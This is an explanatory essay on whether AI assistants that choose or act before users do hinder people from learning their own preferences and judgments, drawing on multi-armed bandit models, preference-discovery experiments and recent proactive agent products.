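# Does AI assistance stop people from learning their own preferences and judgments?

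## What it means to learn your own preferences

People learn much of what they like by choosing something, living with the result and choosing again. They learn to judge well in a similar way, for instance whether a rent is too high or a contract is unfair. Artificial intelligence (AI) assistants can now do part of the choosing. When an assistant chooses for them, people may learn less, or they may encounter things they would never have picked and learn more. Here, a preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants or values them, and the person may not fully know their own. Judgment means both a person's own assessment of what is true, good or best to do and the ability to reach that assessment unaided.

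Someone who moves to a new city and knows nobody there might hand much of the settling-in to an assistant. It picks a restaurant every Friday and narrows sixty flats to a shortlist of four. When two job offers arrive, it drafts an acceptance of one and a refusal of the other. These are all examples of early action, in which the assistant chooses, answers or acts before the person has tried, compared or decided. The newcomer may well eat better and live somewhere nicer than they would have alone, but they miss something different with each task.

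In the restaurant example, the newcomer may learn their preferences by trying places. Someone choosing alone sometimes goes to an unpromising place just to see what it's like. This is exploration, which means trying an option to learn about it rather than because it looks best now. The multi-armed bandit, a mathematical model of repeated choice among options whose average payoffs the chooser must learn by trying them, formalizes the trade-off between exploring and choosing what looks best now. An assistant that books Italian places for months after one good Italian dinner prevents this exploration. But an assistant could also book more adventurously than the newcomer would, and so give them more of this experience.

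The newcomer loses some chances to feel what a flat is like, because they never stand in the fifty-six rejected ones, hear the road or notice the dark kitchen. They also miss the work of comparing. Someone who compares many listings has to work out whether a second bedroom is worth ten more minutes on the train, and may learn something from doing so, whichever flat they take. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task.

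With the drafted replies, the newcomer can still read both offers but only has to agree with the draft instead of deciding for themselves. It is unclear whether deciding teaches a person anything they haven't already learned from trying, feeling and comparing. Researchers cannot tell from a study that removes all four at once.

### Wrong, or undecided

The newcomer might tell the assistant that space matters most, take the large flat at the end of the line and hate the journey within a month. People can also be wrong about much smaller preferences. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used written scenarios to find out when people would want AI to draft something for them. Participants ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but their choices depended on how much effort the writing would take, and urgency hardly mattered. Systems designed around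 the stated preferences did worse than systems that did not use them. The study covers only preferences for getting help in imagined situations, and it does not follow how people come to correct their mistakes.

People can only make that kind of mistake about a preference they already have, and sometimes they don't have one yet. Preference discovery means learning through experience about a preference that already existed. The newcomer was always going to be miserable living above a busy road, and learns this in the first month of doing it. Preference construction means forming a preference while choosing, comparing or being asked. The newcomer had no preference between balconies and gardens until two listings arrived together, and might have formed the opposite one if different listings had arrived.

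How an assistant can go wrong depends on whether the preference already exists. If the newcomer already dislikes noise, a shortlist of noisy flats is an error, and they will probably notice. If the shortlist helps form the preference it then satisfies, there was no earlier preference for it to get wrong. The newcomer's later contentment therefore doesn't show whether the assistant matched a preference or helped form one.

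*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models shoppers who cannot yet say what they want. A product has a set of features, and at any point in the conversation the shopper has preferences about only some of them. The model sorts features by what the assistant must do to learn the shopper's preference. For a "search" feature, such as price, the assistant only has to ask. For an "experience" feature, it has to show examples, because the shopper knows what they like only when they see it. For a "credence" feature, such as the type of fabric, it has to give an explanation first. The researchers had 25 people imagine buying a sweater and asked each about ten features. Every participant got stuck on at least one feature and asked for examples or an explanation. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

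Saracay and colleagues call this construction. But their model gives each shopper a target item from the start, and the shopper's preferred value for every feature is the value that item has. The shopper is learning about something fixed, which is discovery in the sense above. The sweater study can't show whether participants constructed or discovered their preferences, because any written preference counted as a success and a participant could have made one up on the spot. The study does make a good case that asking people what they want is often not enough, and the help it gave looks more like teaching people than choosing for them.

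### What has an answer key

The newcomer's taste for Ethiopian food can't be right or wrong, though they can badly mispredict how much they will enjoy a meal. Some judgments have correct answers, such as whether the rent is above the going rate for the street or whether the salary will cover it. Others, such as whether the work is worth doing, may have no answer that people would agree on. Choosing between two job offers usually involves both kinds of judgment and a good deal of preference.

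Most experiments on AI help use tasks with right answers, because these are much easier to score. If people who practised algebra with an assistant later do worse at algebra, that is a finding about skill and perhaps about judgment. Applying it to whether people know what they like requires a further argument.

Doing well with help is also different from being able to do well without it. Saracay and colleagues tested five leading AI models as shopping assistants for simulated shoppers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it started with the full list of preferences. When the shopper began with only a few of those preferences and had up to five turns of conversation before picking from the assistant's recommendations, the shopper chose the right item 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% under these conditions in any of the three product categories.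 The researchers attribute the low scores to how little the shoppers learned about their own preferences, not to the models' ability to search.

Even that measures the person and the assistant together. An unaided test measures what the person can do once the assistant is switched off. For example, a newcomer could choose restaurants from a dozen unfamiliar menus, and the test would be whether they enjoy the ones they pick. A year of excellent Friday meals chosen with the assistant does not guarantee a good result. A poor result could also have more than one cause. Someone who chose flats shrewdly in their last city but no longer can has undergone deskilling, while a nineteen-year-old renting for the first time never had the skill. Help can also build skill by acting as scaffolding, the temporary support that lets a learner do what they could not yet do alone.

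### Advice, suggestions and action

The newcomer can ask where to eat, the assistant can send an unrequested idea at five o'clock on Friday, or it can book the table. Researchers who study software that takes the initiative draw similar but not identical distinctions. *The New Social Image* (2026) distinguishes reactive systems, which wait for a request; proactive ones, which act ahead of any request; and autonomous ones, which decide and act without confirmation. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) also counts acting without explicit instructions as proactive, and calls for a shared account of how proactivity differs from autonomy and automation. "Proactive" therefore covers both the Friday message and the booked table. The two affect someone's learning very differently, because only the message leaves the decision open.

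Letting an assistant book the table is delegation, which means having it make or carry out a choice on one's behalf. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that most research on trust in AI has looked at advice, where the human still decides, and that handing over a whole task is different.

It is also an act that large companies now sell. In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and make payments (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*). Three weeks later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a rival called Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". By December Dots had moved from a $100 monthly plan to a $20 one. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases proactively, depending on which accounts the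 user opens to them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

The new-city example is close to what some products already do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that Dots "find ways to help before you ask", and one of its examples is a Dot that watches several websites for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. In *Dots opens up*, the reporter Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a Dot on a phone and then, with no further input, getting notifications about things it had spotted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that Dots text some users proactively, and describe a trial feature in the company's coding tool, Codex, that suggests the user's next message and is on by default.

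OpenAI restricts how its proactive agents, called Dots, can buy things. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase through its payment system requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The research Dots do between conversations, without being asked, is read-only, according to Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026). So for now these agents do much of the searching and comparing, and the user makes the final decision to buy. OpenAI expects this to change, and in a statement that Steele quotes, it looks forward to users who "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits set beforehand, such as a spending cap.

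A user's final approval of an agent's work can mean a lot or very little. Wheeler and colleagues open with an invented character, Maya, whose agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed dinner. She approves all four with a tap, but hesitates when it offers to write up her therapy journal and negotiate her pay. Their survey of 289 US adults, covering 45 tasks, found a similar pattern. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional matters, and those who worried that automation would reduce their personal fulfilment wanted less of it. Many were happy for an agent to do most of a task if they kept oversight or the final decision. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a project on proactive assistants, treats this control as a setting that each user might choose, such as requiring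 the assistant to always ask before purchases over $50.

The survey records what people say they want from an agent, but the drafting study showed that people misjudge what help they want from AI. The survey also did not measure what people learn from making the final decision themselves.

### A claim that could turn out false

Suppose people use an assistant that acts before they ask for some months, and then it is taken away. The testable worry is that they will know less about what they like and judge less well than similar people who chose for themselves or got help only on request. The rival claim is that they will know more, because the assistant introduced them to options they would never have tried otherwise.

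A 2012 short story by Ken Liu, which Jun (2026) retells in *Are we offloading too much of our thinking to AI?*, illustrates the worry. An assistant called Tilly chooses the hero's breakfast and finds his dates. He enjoys its recommendations but has no idea what he would want for breakfast without it. There are faint signs of something similar outside fiction. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of help that the system initiates, suggests from participants' accounts that users may begin to put off judging or acting in the hope that help will come. In the same study, 22 participants favoured such help and three wanted more autonomy. These findings concern how people come to rely on help, but the study didn't test what they could do afterwards.

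The rival claim has a plausible mechanism but, so far, about as little direct support. A writer who must type a request gets suggestions only on matters they already thought to ask about. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later work, that unrequested suggestions might overcome this limit and widen the writer's range of ideas. One participant who saw unrequested themes felt that "my territory was invaded".

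How an assistant affects the newcomer's experience depends largely on what they would have done alone. It could greatly narrow their experience if they would have wandered the city and eaten in many different places, but almost any assistant, even a rather conservative one, would widen it if they would have gone to the same noodle bar by the office every week.

An ideal experiment would therefore randomly assign several hundred people who had just moved to have no assistant, an assistant that answers when asked, one that makes suggestions unasked, or one that makes bookings for them. After six months, the researchers would take the assistants away. Each person would then predict how much they would enjoy a dozen unfamiliar restaurants, eat at them, and rate the meals. The closer their predicted ranking is to the ranking from their ratings, the better they know their own taste. To test judgment,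 the researchers could ask the same people to estimate the rents of flats whose real rents the researchers know.

People might perfectly predict their own tastes even if the assistant had formed them, so good predictions alone would not show whether people had discovered existing preferences or acquired new ones. To test this, the assistants could randomly steer half their users towards one cuisine and half towards another of equal quality, then have everyone try both before giving final ratings. A lasting difference between the two groups' ratings would mean that the steering had shaped what people liked.

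To isolate the effect of deciding, the researchers could pair each person who chose alone with a partner whom the assistant sent to the same restaurants in the same order. The match would be imperfect because the meals would suit the chooser's taste better than the partner's, but only the chooser would have compared restaurants and decided. The researchers would also need ratings of the dinners eaten during the six months, because a newcomer might reasonably accept learning a little less about their own taste in exchange for eating far better.

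## Mathematical models of helping someone who does not yet know what they like

An experiment on that scale takes months and a lot of money. Building a mathematical model is faster and cheaper, and it requires stating exactly what the assistant knows and what counts as success. Most of the models below cover preference, not judgment. They treat how much a person likes each option as fixed, so the learning they describe is preference discovery.

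They build on the multi-armed bandit, whose name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". For the newcomer to the city, the machines are restaurants, each round of play is a dinner and the payoff is how much they enjoy it. Suppose the best option pays M on average, option k pays mₖ, and the player has picked option k nₖ times. The player's regret is the total they have lost by not picking the best option every time:

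regret = Σ (M − mₖ) × nₖ, summed over all the options.

Ten dinners at a place worth 0.5, when a place worth 0.7 was open, add up to a regret of 2.

A greedy player always picks the option with the best average so far, and can get stuck. One bad dinner at the best restaurant in town gives it a low average, and a greedy diner never goes back to correct it. Picking at random some of the time solves this but leads to some poor dinners. Every strategy loses something by exploring. For any strategy, there are bandits on which its expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The best strategies achieve that rate, so they lose less and less per round.

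### A request, a substitution and a dinner

Researchers often model AI help as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales this up to about 10^400 possible goals, but the simulated person still knows exactly which one is right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes the objective is "known to the human" and unknown to the robot at the start.

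As a research intern in 2017, Lawrence Chan worked on dropping the standard model's assumption that people know their own reward function. In *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan (2026) recalls finding this assumption "very weird", because it is hard to predict whether you will like durian or cilantro before tasting it. The project became the assistive multi-armed bandit, which Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) set out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*.

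In each round, the person first requests an option, based on what they have tried so far and how rewarding it was. The helper, which has a record of past requests and of its own past choices, then carries out either that request or a different option. Finally, the person experiences the reward from the option the helper chose. For example, the newcomer asks for noodles, the assistant books an Ethiopian restaurant, and the newcomer eats there and finds out how much they like the meal. The assistant isn't told how much they liked it and has to guess from what they ask for next.

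The helper aims to keep the pair's regret low. It can help by sending the person to options they would have neglected and by ignoring requests that look like mistakes, even though it has less information about the payoffs than the person does.

### Taking requests at face value

Ignoring slips works very well for someone who already knows what they like. Suppose a diner knows the best restaurant but sometimes asks for another by mistake, and the mistakes don't depend on what happened before. Proposition 1 concerns a helper that always carries out the most frequent request to date. If p is the share of requests that go to the best option and qₖ the share that go to option k, then the pair's expected regret, however long they continue, is at most

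Σ (M − mₖ) / (√p − √qₖ)², summed over the worse options.

If two restaurants are worth 0.7 and 0.5 and a diner requests the better one 95% of the time, the diner's total expected loss with the helper is limited to about 0.35 payoff units, however many dinners there are. Without the helper, the same diner would lose 0.01 per dinner on average and pass that total after 36 dinners. Under Proposition 3, which generalises part of this result, the same helper eventually settles on the best option for anyone who requests it most often, including someone who is still learning.

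But a person who is still learning may never get to that point. For such people, Chan and colleagues use a weaker standard called consistency, which requires the average regret per round to shrink to zero in the long run. Proposition 2 shows that anyone who most often requests the option with the best average so far can be paired with a helper that makes the pair consistent. The helper sets aside some rounds for trying each option, and these rounds become rarer but never stop. In all other rounds, it carries out the person's most frequent request. The trials give the person accurate averages, so they come to request the best option most often.

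The guarantee does not hold without those trials. Proposition 4 pairs a purely greedy learner with the helper that follows the most frequent request, and gives them two options, one of known value and one unknown. If the person requests the known option in a round when the helper also carries it out, neither will ever change, because the person learns nothing new from the payoff and the request adds to the known option's lead. This happens with a probability above zero even when the unknown option is better, and the pair then loses the same amount every round by not choosing it.

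An example with a slightly different diner makes the danger clearer. The noodle bar by the office is always worth 0.5. An Ethiopian restaurant is worth 1 on a good night and 0 on a bad one, and 70% of nights are good, so its average is 0.7. The newcomer has eaten at the noodle bar five times. They try the Ethiopian restaurant once, on a bad night, so their average for it is 0. After that, they choose the restaurant with the best average so far in 90% of rounds and choose at random in the other 10%. Half of the random choices are for the Ethiopian restaurant, so they retry it in 5% of rounds, or about 2.5 times in 50, if their average for it stays below the noodle bar's.

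Left alone, the newcomer will probably start to correct the mistake. The newcomer has a 92% chance of retrying the restaurant at least once in 50 rounds, and each retry has a 70% chance of being a good night. One good night raises the restaurant's average to 0.5, equal to the noodle bar's. A second in a row raises it to two-thirds, and the newcomer starts going there on purpose.

The model can also include an assistant that knows about those first six dinners and always books the most frequent request. The noodle bar leads by five requests to one, so the assistant books noodles each time the newcomer asks to try the Ethiopian restaurant again. The chance that random requests ever close the gap is below one in 100,000. The newcomer's average for the better restaurant stays at 0, and they lose 0.2 per dinner, or 10 over 50 dinners. The assistant still books what the newcomer asked for about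 95% of the time, which would impress anyone checking its logs.

In the worked example, the assistant causes the harm by blocking the retries that would have corrected the newcomer's mistake. In the proof of Proposition 4, by contrast, the learner makes no random choices and would abandon the Ethiopian restaurant after one bad night with or without an assistant. The proposition shows that one kind of assistant fails to help such a learner, while Proposition 2 shows that another kind would succeed. Both the example and Proposition 4 depend on an assistant that treats early requests as settled preferences.

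### What requests can tell a helper

Someone who chooses badly alone can be very easy to help. One example is a diner who returns to a restaurant after a good meal and switches to another at random after a bad one, where every meal is either good or bad. Alone, this diner never settles on a restaurant, and their regret grows in proportion to the number of dinners. But a helper can infer how every meal went, because the diner asks for the same restaurant again only after a good one. The helper can then use this record to follow the best bandit strategy. By Proposition 5, the diner with the right helper does as well as the best possible player.

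Proposition 6 turns this into a general limit. Suppose there are N options and the helper picks a wrong one with probability at most f. Then the person's requests so far must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits

of information about which option is best. With four restaurants and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. (With only two options the limit falls to zero or below and rules nothing out.) A corollary adds that the requests must carry at least as much information about what the person has experienced. The helper has no other source. If neither of them has ever caused the newcomer to eat Ethiopian food, no amount of clever inference from noodle orders will show whether they like it.

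Two papers support the idea that a helper learns most while the person is still exploring. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study how to estimate the payoffs of a bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, by watching someone learn to play it. Watching an expert who has settled on the best option reveals little about how the others compare. Watching someone who is still learning reveals more, and the more they explore, the better the estimates can be. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tries to recover the learner's own estimates of the payoffs as they change. It uses only the rounds in which the learner is still actively exploring, because the calculation becomes unstable once they settle. An assistant that discourages early exploration therefore loses information it needs.

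### How much modelling the learning matters

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people. Each simulation had four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A player who knew the best option from the start would get a total reward of about 40 on average. They trained one neural network to help each type of simulated learner, and another to help someone who already knew their tastes but sometimes chose at random. They then measured how much each helper changed the total reward compared with no help.

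| How the simulated person chooses | Helper trained on this kind of learner | Helper trained on someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours options it is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
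| Gittins index: close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The first row shows the newcomer from the worked example, with four restaurants instead of two. The helper's assumption that they already knew their tastes lowered their reward by almost a tenth of what a perfectly informed player would earn. The harm from this wrong assumption is smaller in most rows and disappears in one. The upper-credible-limit learner, which psychologists and engineers have used to model how people actually play bandits, gained 1.28 even from a helper that ignored learning. The near-optimal Gittins player did worse with every helper than alone. This is partly a failure of training, since a helper can always avoid doing harm by carrying out each request unchanged.

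The learner that repeats its choice after a win gained the most from help. Its regret fell to 3.5, close to the best unaided player's 3.2, as Proposition 5 would predict. Across twelve variants of the learners, regret with help tended to be lower when the learner's first five requests carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

A helper designed for someone who is still learning can make their results worse if it assumes the wrong learning strategy. The first learner in the table gained only from the helper trained on its own strategy. A helper trained on Thompson sampling worsened its result by 2.18, and one trained on the upper-credible-limit learner worsened it by 2.20. The helper trained on that first learner, however, improved the results of all four imperfect learners. It may be a reasonable starting point for a designer who doesn't know how a user learns,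 though these are five well-defined strategies and real diners may follow none of them.

### Explore, observe, then act

In a second version of the model, the helper moves first. Each round it either picks an option itself or lets the person pick. The helper learns about the person only in rounds when the person picks, so each time it picks an option itself, it gives up a chance to learn.

The trained helpers acted in three stages. At first the helper picked options evenly, so that the person experienced all of them. It then let the person choose and observed their choices. For the remaining rounds it picked whatever the person seemed to like best. The first stage appeared only when Chan and colleagues trained the helper on someone who was still learning their tastes, because someone who already knows their tastes doesn't need to try every option.

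In the worked example, such an assistant might book the Ethiopian restaurant ten more times before asking the newcomer for a preference. There is about an 85% chance that the restaurant's average would then be above the noodle bar's. If the restaurant were poor, with a good night only 30% of the time, the newcomer would miss an expected 2 good nights over the ten dinners, compared with 10 over 50 dinners from ignoring a restaurant that really has a good night 70% of the time. The model thus gives some support to the claim that early action can widen experience, provided the assistant acts to show the person something and not because it believes it already knows what they like.

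*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar design from a different starting point. The user in this model accepts or rejects each recommendation, learns from the ones they accept, and never reports how much they enjoyed anything. They reject an option only when experience has shown it to be clearly worse than another. Early acceptances are therefore very weak evidence of what the user likes, because someone who has tried almost nothing has no grounds to refuse. The method first recommends options the user is likely to accept, so that they gain experience, and only later starts to drop options they reject.

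Their analysis also shows how much longer it takes to learn from someone who is still learning. If the system sees the actual payoffs, the number of recommendations it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of ending with the wrong option. If it sees only acceptances and rejections, and the user is of standard caution, the number grows roughly with 1/δ. Cutting the permitted error from 10% to 1% therefore roughly doubles the number needed in the first case and multiplies it by about ten in the second. In one set of simulations with five options and a 2% permitted error, the two-stage method took 879 recommendations on average and found the right option in every trial. A leading standard method, which takes responses at face value, took 1,148 and was right 96% of the time. At one dinner every Friday, 879 recommendations would take the newcomer 17 years, so a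 real assistant would also have to ask the newcomer how good each dinner was.

### Suggestions that people can refuse

In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested assistants that could suggest choices but not override them. The 52 participants played six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time, with payoffs of zero to four points. They named the machine they wanted, saw what a software agent would pick, and could then choose any machine. Each person played alone and with four different agents. The points had the same value for every participant, so the study measures how well people learn facts about payoffs, which is closer to judgment than to preference.

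People playing alone had an average regret of 23. Only one agent helped them do better. It explored widely at first, then increasingly chose the option that looked best as the pulls ran out, and it had a regret of 22 when playing alone. A very similar agent that did not adjust to the time left had a regret of 23 alone, but its team results were 6 points worse. How well an agent played alone was therefore a poor guide to how much it helped people.

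People switched to the agent's suggestion after seeing it in only about 4% of decisions, roughly once per game, but they played differently later. They took an average of 5.4 pulls to reach the machines the best agent would have suggested when they played without it, and fewer than two when they played with it. Pandya and colleagues also sorted participants by hand into 21 who explored early and then settled, and 31 who kept exploring throughout. In the first group, 57% did best with the agent that behaved like them. In the second, only 16% did, while 39% did best with a greedier agent that was much weaker on its own. Because the groups were small and sorted after the fact, this difference is only suggestive. The study did not test whether people had become better players once the agents were gone.

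Good suggestions can also leave people worse off. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, prove this with a very small example. A user can turn left and collect 0.5, or turn right and reach a second fork, where right pays 1 and left costs 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user who turns left at the start gets 0.5, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second fork. Suppose an assistant always suggests going right and the user follows each suggestion with probability α. Their expected payoff becomes

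(1 − α)/2 + α².

This is better than 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 0.25 it is about 0.44, because the assistant has talked the user out of a safe choice and into a situation where they need its advice again and probably won't take it.

The damage comes from following only some of the advice. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) consider a person who either follows all of the advice or ignores all of it. For that person, the best plan is also the best advice, however likely they are to follow it. At the fork, a user with a 25% chance of accepting the whole plan would have an expected value of 0.625.

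Dieckow and Murena propose that the assistant estimate how often a user accepts suggestions and what they do when they don't, then suggest whatever works best given both. In a simulated grid world, this did better than suggesting the ideal moves when users accepted 30% of suggestions or fewer. It did worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would accept suggestions. The simulated users did not learn from the outcomes, but a real person who got bad results from following the advice might learn from them or stop following it.

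### Tastes that move, and learning that doesn't count

Nearly all of these models assume that the payoffs stay fixed. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, one of the few bandit studies in which the payoff is how much real people like something. The 316 participants who passed the attention checks each read 50 comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. One group read the series in rotation, while another read the same comics one series at a time. If tastes were fixed, the two groups should have given each series about the same average rating.

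The averages differed reliably for three of the five series, by as much as 0.57 points, in a session of under half an hour. People who rarely read comics preferred the rotation, and daily readers preferred the blocks. Boredom could explain much of this, so the study doesn't show that people formed new preferences. But the result means that when an assistant explores on someone's behalf, the order in which it shows things can affect how much that person appears to like them.

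Of the participants who picked the next series themselves, 81% felt that the comics had matched their preferences. This was the highest share of any group, though one of the algorithms came within a percentage point. Their total enjoyment was 319 out of a possible 450, against 324 for the best algorithm, which tried all five series in turn and then committed to the best one. Choosing for themselves also did not clearly help people remember what they had liked. They were right about 71% of their past ratings, compared with 77% for people with the best algorithm. These comparisons, which Leqi and colleagues call exploratory, are weak evidence against the idea that choosing in itself teaches people about their tastes, at least over 50 comics.

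The assistive bandit has never been tested on real people in this way. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple strategies in place of human behaviour, and that nothing in their setting changes from round to round except what the person knows. Chan, who has since become more critical of the work, thinks that no one in AI safety has really built on it and that models of this family were too hard to apply to large AI systems. By 2022, developers were training those systems on which answers people said they preferred, without explicitly allowing for people being unsure what they prefer. Chan has mixed feelings about narrowing the project to bandits, which got the paper published but removed much of what had made the original idea interesting.

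A more basic limit, for the question of what people learn, is that the assistive bandit rewards the helper for high payoffs, whether or not the person learns anything. With the right helper, the learner that stays after a win and switches after a loss matches the best possible player, but it remembers only its last meal. If the helper were removed after a year, this learner would go back to wandering between good restaurants and bad ones. Even a person with a better memory may learn only part of their own ranking. In the final stage of the three-stage pattern, the newcomer eats at their favourite restaurant every time, and if it closes they may have little idea which of the others they like best.

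Whether a helper teaches as a side effect depends on who makes the final decision. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a case of judgment in which an algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor sees and the doctor makes the prediction. In one example, the doctor gives far too much weight to the most informative of three tests. If the algorithm shows only the other two, the doctor's error is 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on every later one, because the doctor never learns to read the missing test. If it shows all three, the error starts at 0.2525 but then falls to zero for a doctor who learns a test's true weight after one use, so the total error is lower by the third patient. An algorithm that gives more weight to future patients therefore teaches more, even though its only goal is accuracy. It needs the doctor to understand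 the tests because the doctor makes the prediction. If the algorithm could predict by itself, it could reach zero error on the first patient without the doctor learning anything.

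## How people discover or form preferences by choosing

The bandit models assume that people have fixed tastes and learn them by experience. In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed much the same about real people, an idea known as the discovered preference hypothesis. Many psychologists think instead that people often make up a preference when they have to choose. Experiments on both views suggest what a person might lose when an assistant chooses first, though none involved AI. Most concern preferences, but two deal with political opinions, which are closer to judgments.

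### Why some tastes stay unknown

Trying something new usually means giving up something familiar. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) argue in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that this trade-off keeps people from ever learning some of their tastes. Their 2018 draft of *Preference Discovery* explains the theory using Alice, a perfectly rational consumer for whom they make learning as easy as they can. Alice learns exactly how much she likes something from one proper taste, and she never forgets. She also knows which things she hasn't tried, and will accept a worse meal today if what she learns is likely to make up for it later.

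Suppose the newcomer to the city reasons like Alice. Dinner at the noodle bar is worth 6 to them. They think there is a 20% chance that dinner at the Ethiopian restaurant is worth 9, and that otherwise it is worth 3, so they expect 4.2. By trying it, they lose 1.8 on average that night. If it turns out to be worth 9, they gain 3 at every later dinner, so the expected gain is 0.6 per later dinner. Three later dinners are enough to make up for the expected loss.

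Now suppose they put the chance at only 5%. They expect to lose 2.7 on the trial dinner and gain 0.15 on each later one. If they value each dinner 10% less than the one before it, the future gains are worth a total of 1.35, which is less than the loss. So they will never try the restaurant, however long they live in the city, and won't find out even if it is worth 9.

The theory predicts that people are less likely to learn their tastes if they are impatient, cautious, poor or short of time, and that they are less likely to learn about things that are rare, expensive or unappealing at first sight. Learning also depends on how much of something a person must have before they know whether they like it, an amount Delaney and colleagues call a nibble. A mouthful is enough for an apple, but the nibble is very large for houses, jobs and life partners, so Delaney and colleagues expect people to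 have more trouble learning their tastes in these.

The 2019 version of *Preference Discovery* reports an online experiment with 646 people. In each round, participants spent a small budget on bread, which was always available and worth 65 points, or on whichever of ten invented fruits were on sale. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points. The researchers gave participants an initial guess at each fruit's value, made by adding a random error to the true value. Buying one unit of a fruit replaced the guess with the true value. The game lasted 10 or 20 rounds, and the researchers exchanged participants' points for money.

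After 20 rounds, participants had tried about 87% of the goods, but only half of the participants had tried everything, and only 58% had tried every fruit that was better than bread. By then they had almost stopped trying new goods. They learned roughly one new value per round in rounds 2 to 6, but only about one every twelve rounds in rounds 15 to 18. In the last three rounds, 86% of participants bought nothing new.

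Participants also contradicted themselves, choosing one fruit over another and later doing the opposite. After the fifth round, the rate of these reversals fell by about 0.6 percentage points per round. Learning explains some of the reversals, but people also made plain mistakes. In 21% of choices, they picked a fruit they had already tried over another they knew to be worth more.

Participants also came to underrate the fruits they hadn't tried, because someone who expects too much of a fruit buys it and discovers the mistake, while someone who expects too little doesn't buy it. Their starting guesses were about right on average, but by round 20 they were underrating untried fruits by 15 points. If real tastes work like this, the newcomer's untested dislikes are less reliable than their likes, and an assistant that never books anything they say they dislike will leave their worst mistakes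 uncorrected.

The mistakes lost participants few points, since in round 20 they still got 95.4% of those available. Because the researchers assigned the values and revealed them after one purchase, the experiment shows how people explore but not how well they learn from eating real food. It does show that settled habits are poor evidence that people know their own preferences, because someone who has stopped trying things can look the same as someone who has tried them all. The assistive bandit's helper had the same problem when it followed the most frequent request.

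### When experiences always come together

Even someone who tries plenty of things may struggle to work out what they liked about them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who experiences goods or features in combination and feels only the total satisfaction. The consumer estimates the value of each part from all the combinations they have experienced, much as a regression would. A company or platform that arranges the combinations therefore controls what the consumer can infer.

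Suppose the assistant always books the newcomer a restaurant with live music. The food is worth 8 to them and the music 2, but they believe each is worth 5. They expect an evening with both to be worth 10, and on average it is, so they have no reason to change either estimate, however often they go. Then they go on a night without music. They expected 5 and got 8, so they learn that they had underrated the food. If they remember that the two together are worth 10, they can also work out that the music is worth only 2.

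In the model, the correction is more gradual because any single evening may be unusually good or bad. Suppose the newcomer has had four evenings with both, one with only the food and one with only the music, and that by chance the food-only and music-only evenings were each worth 5. A second evening with only the food, worth 8, raises their estimate of the food from 5 to about 6.1 and lowers their estimate of the music to about 4.1. It also reduces the total expected squared error of the two estimates by about 29%, compared with about 2% for another evening with both.

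In the model, popularity slows learning because an assistant that recommends the combination someone has most often had before gives them more evidence about a total they already know well and almost none about the parts. Della Lena and colleagues prove that this is the most effective way for a provider that doesn't know the person's tastes to slow learning. The most effective single step to speed up learning is to break up the habitual combination, with more of one part and less of the other. Over a long period, the fastest way to learn is to have each part alone, in rotation. Even then, learning about twice as many parts takes four times as many experiences to reach the same total error.

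"Popular" in this proof means common in the person's own past. Della Lena and colleagues compare it to bestseller lists and "trending" pages, but the comparison only holds for people whose habits resemble most other people's. For someone with unusual habits, a bestseller might be unlike their past choices.

A provider that does know what someone gets wrong can do more harm. It can choose a mix in which the errors cancel out, as they did with the music and food, and keep selling it. It can even make an error larger. Suppose the newcomer's usual evening came with the same music but a meal a fifth bigger. The evening would go better than they expected, and they would give the music a little of the credit, even though they already overrated it.

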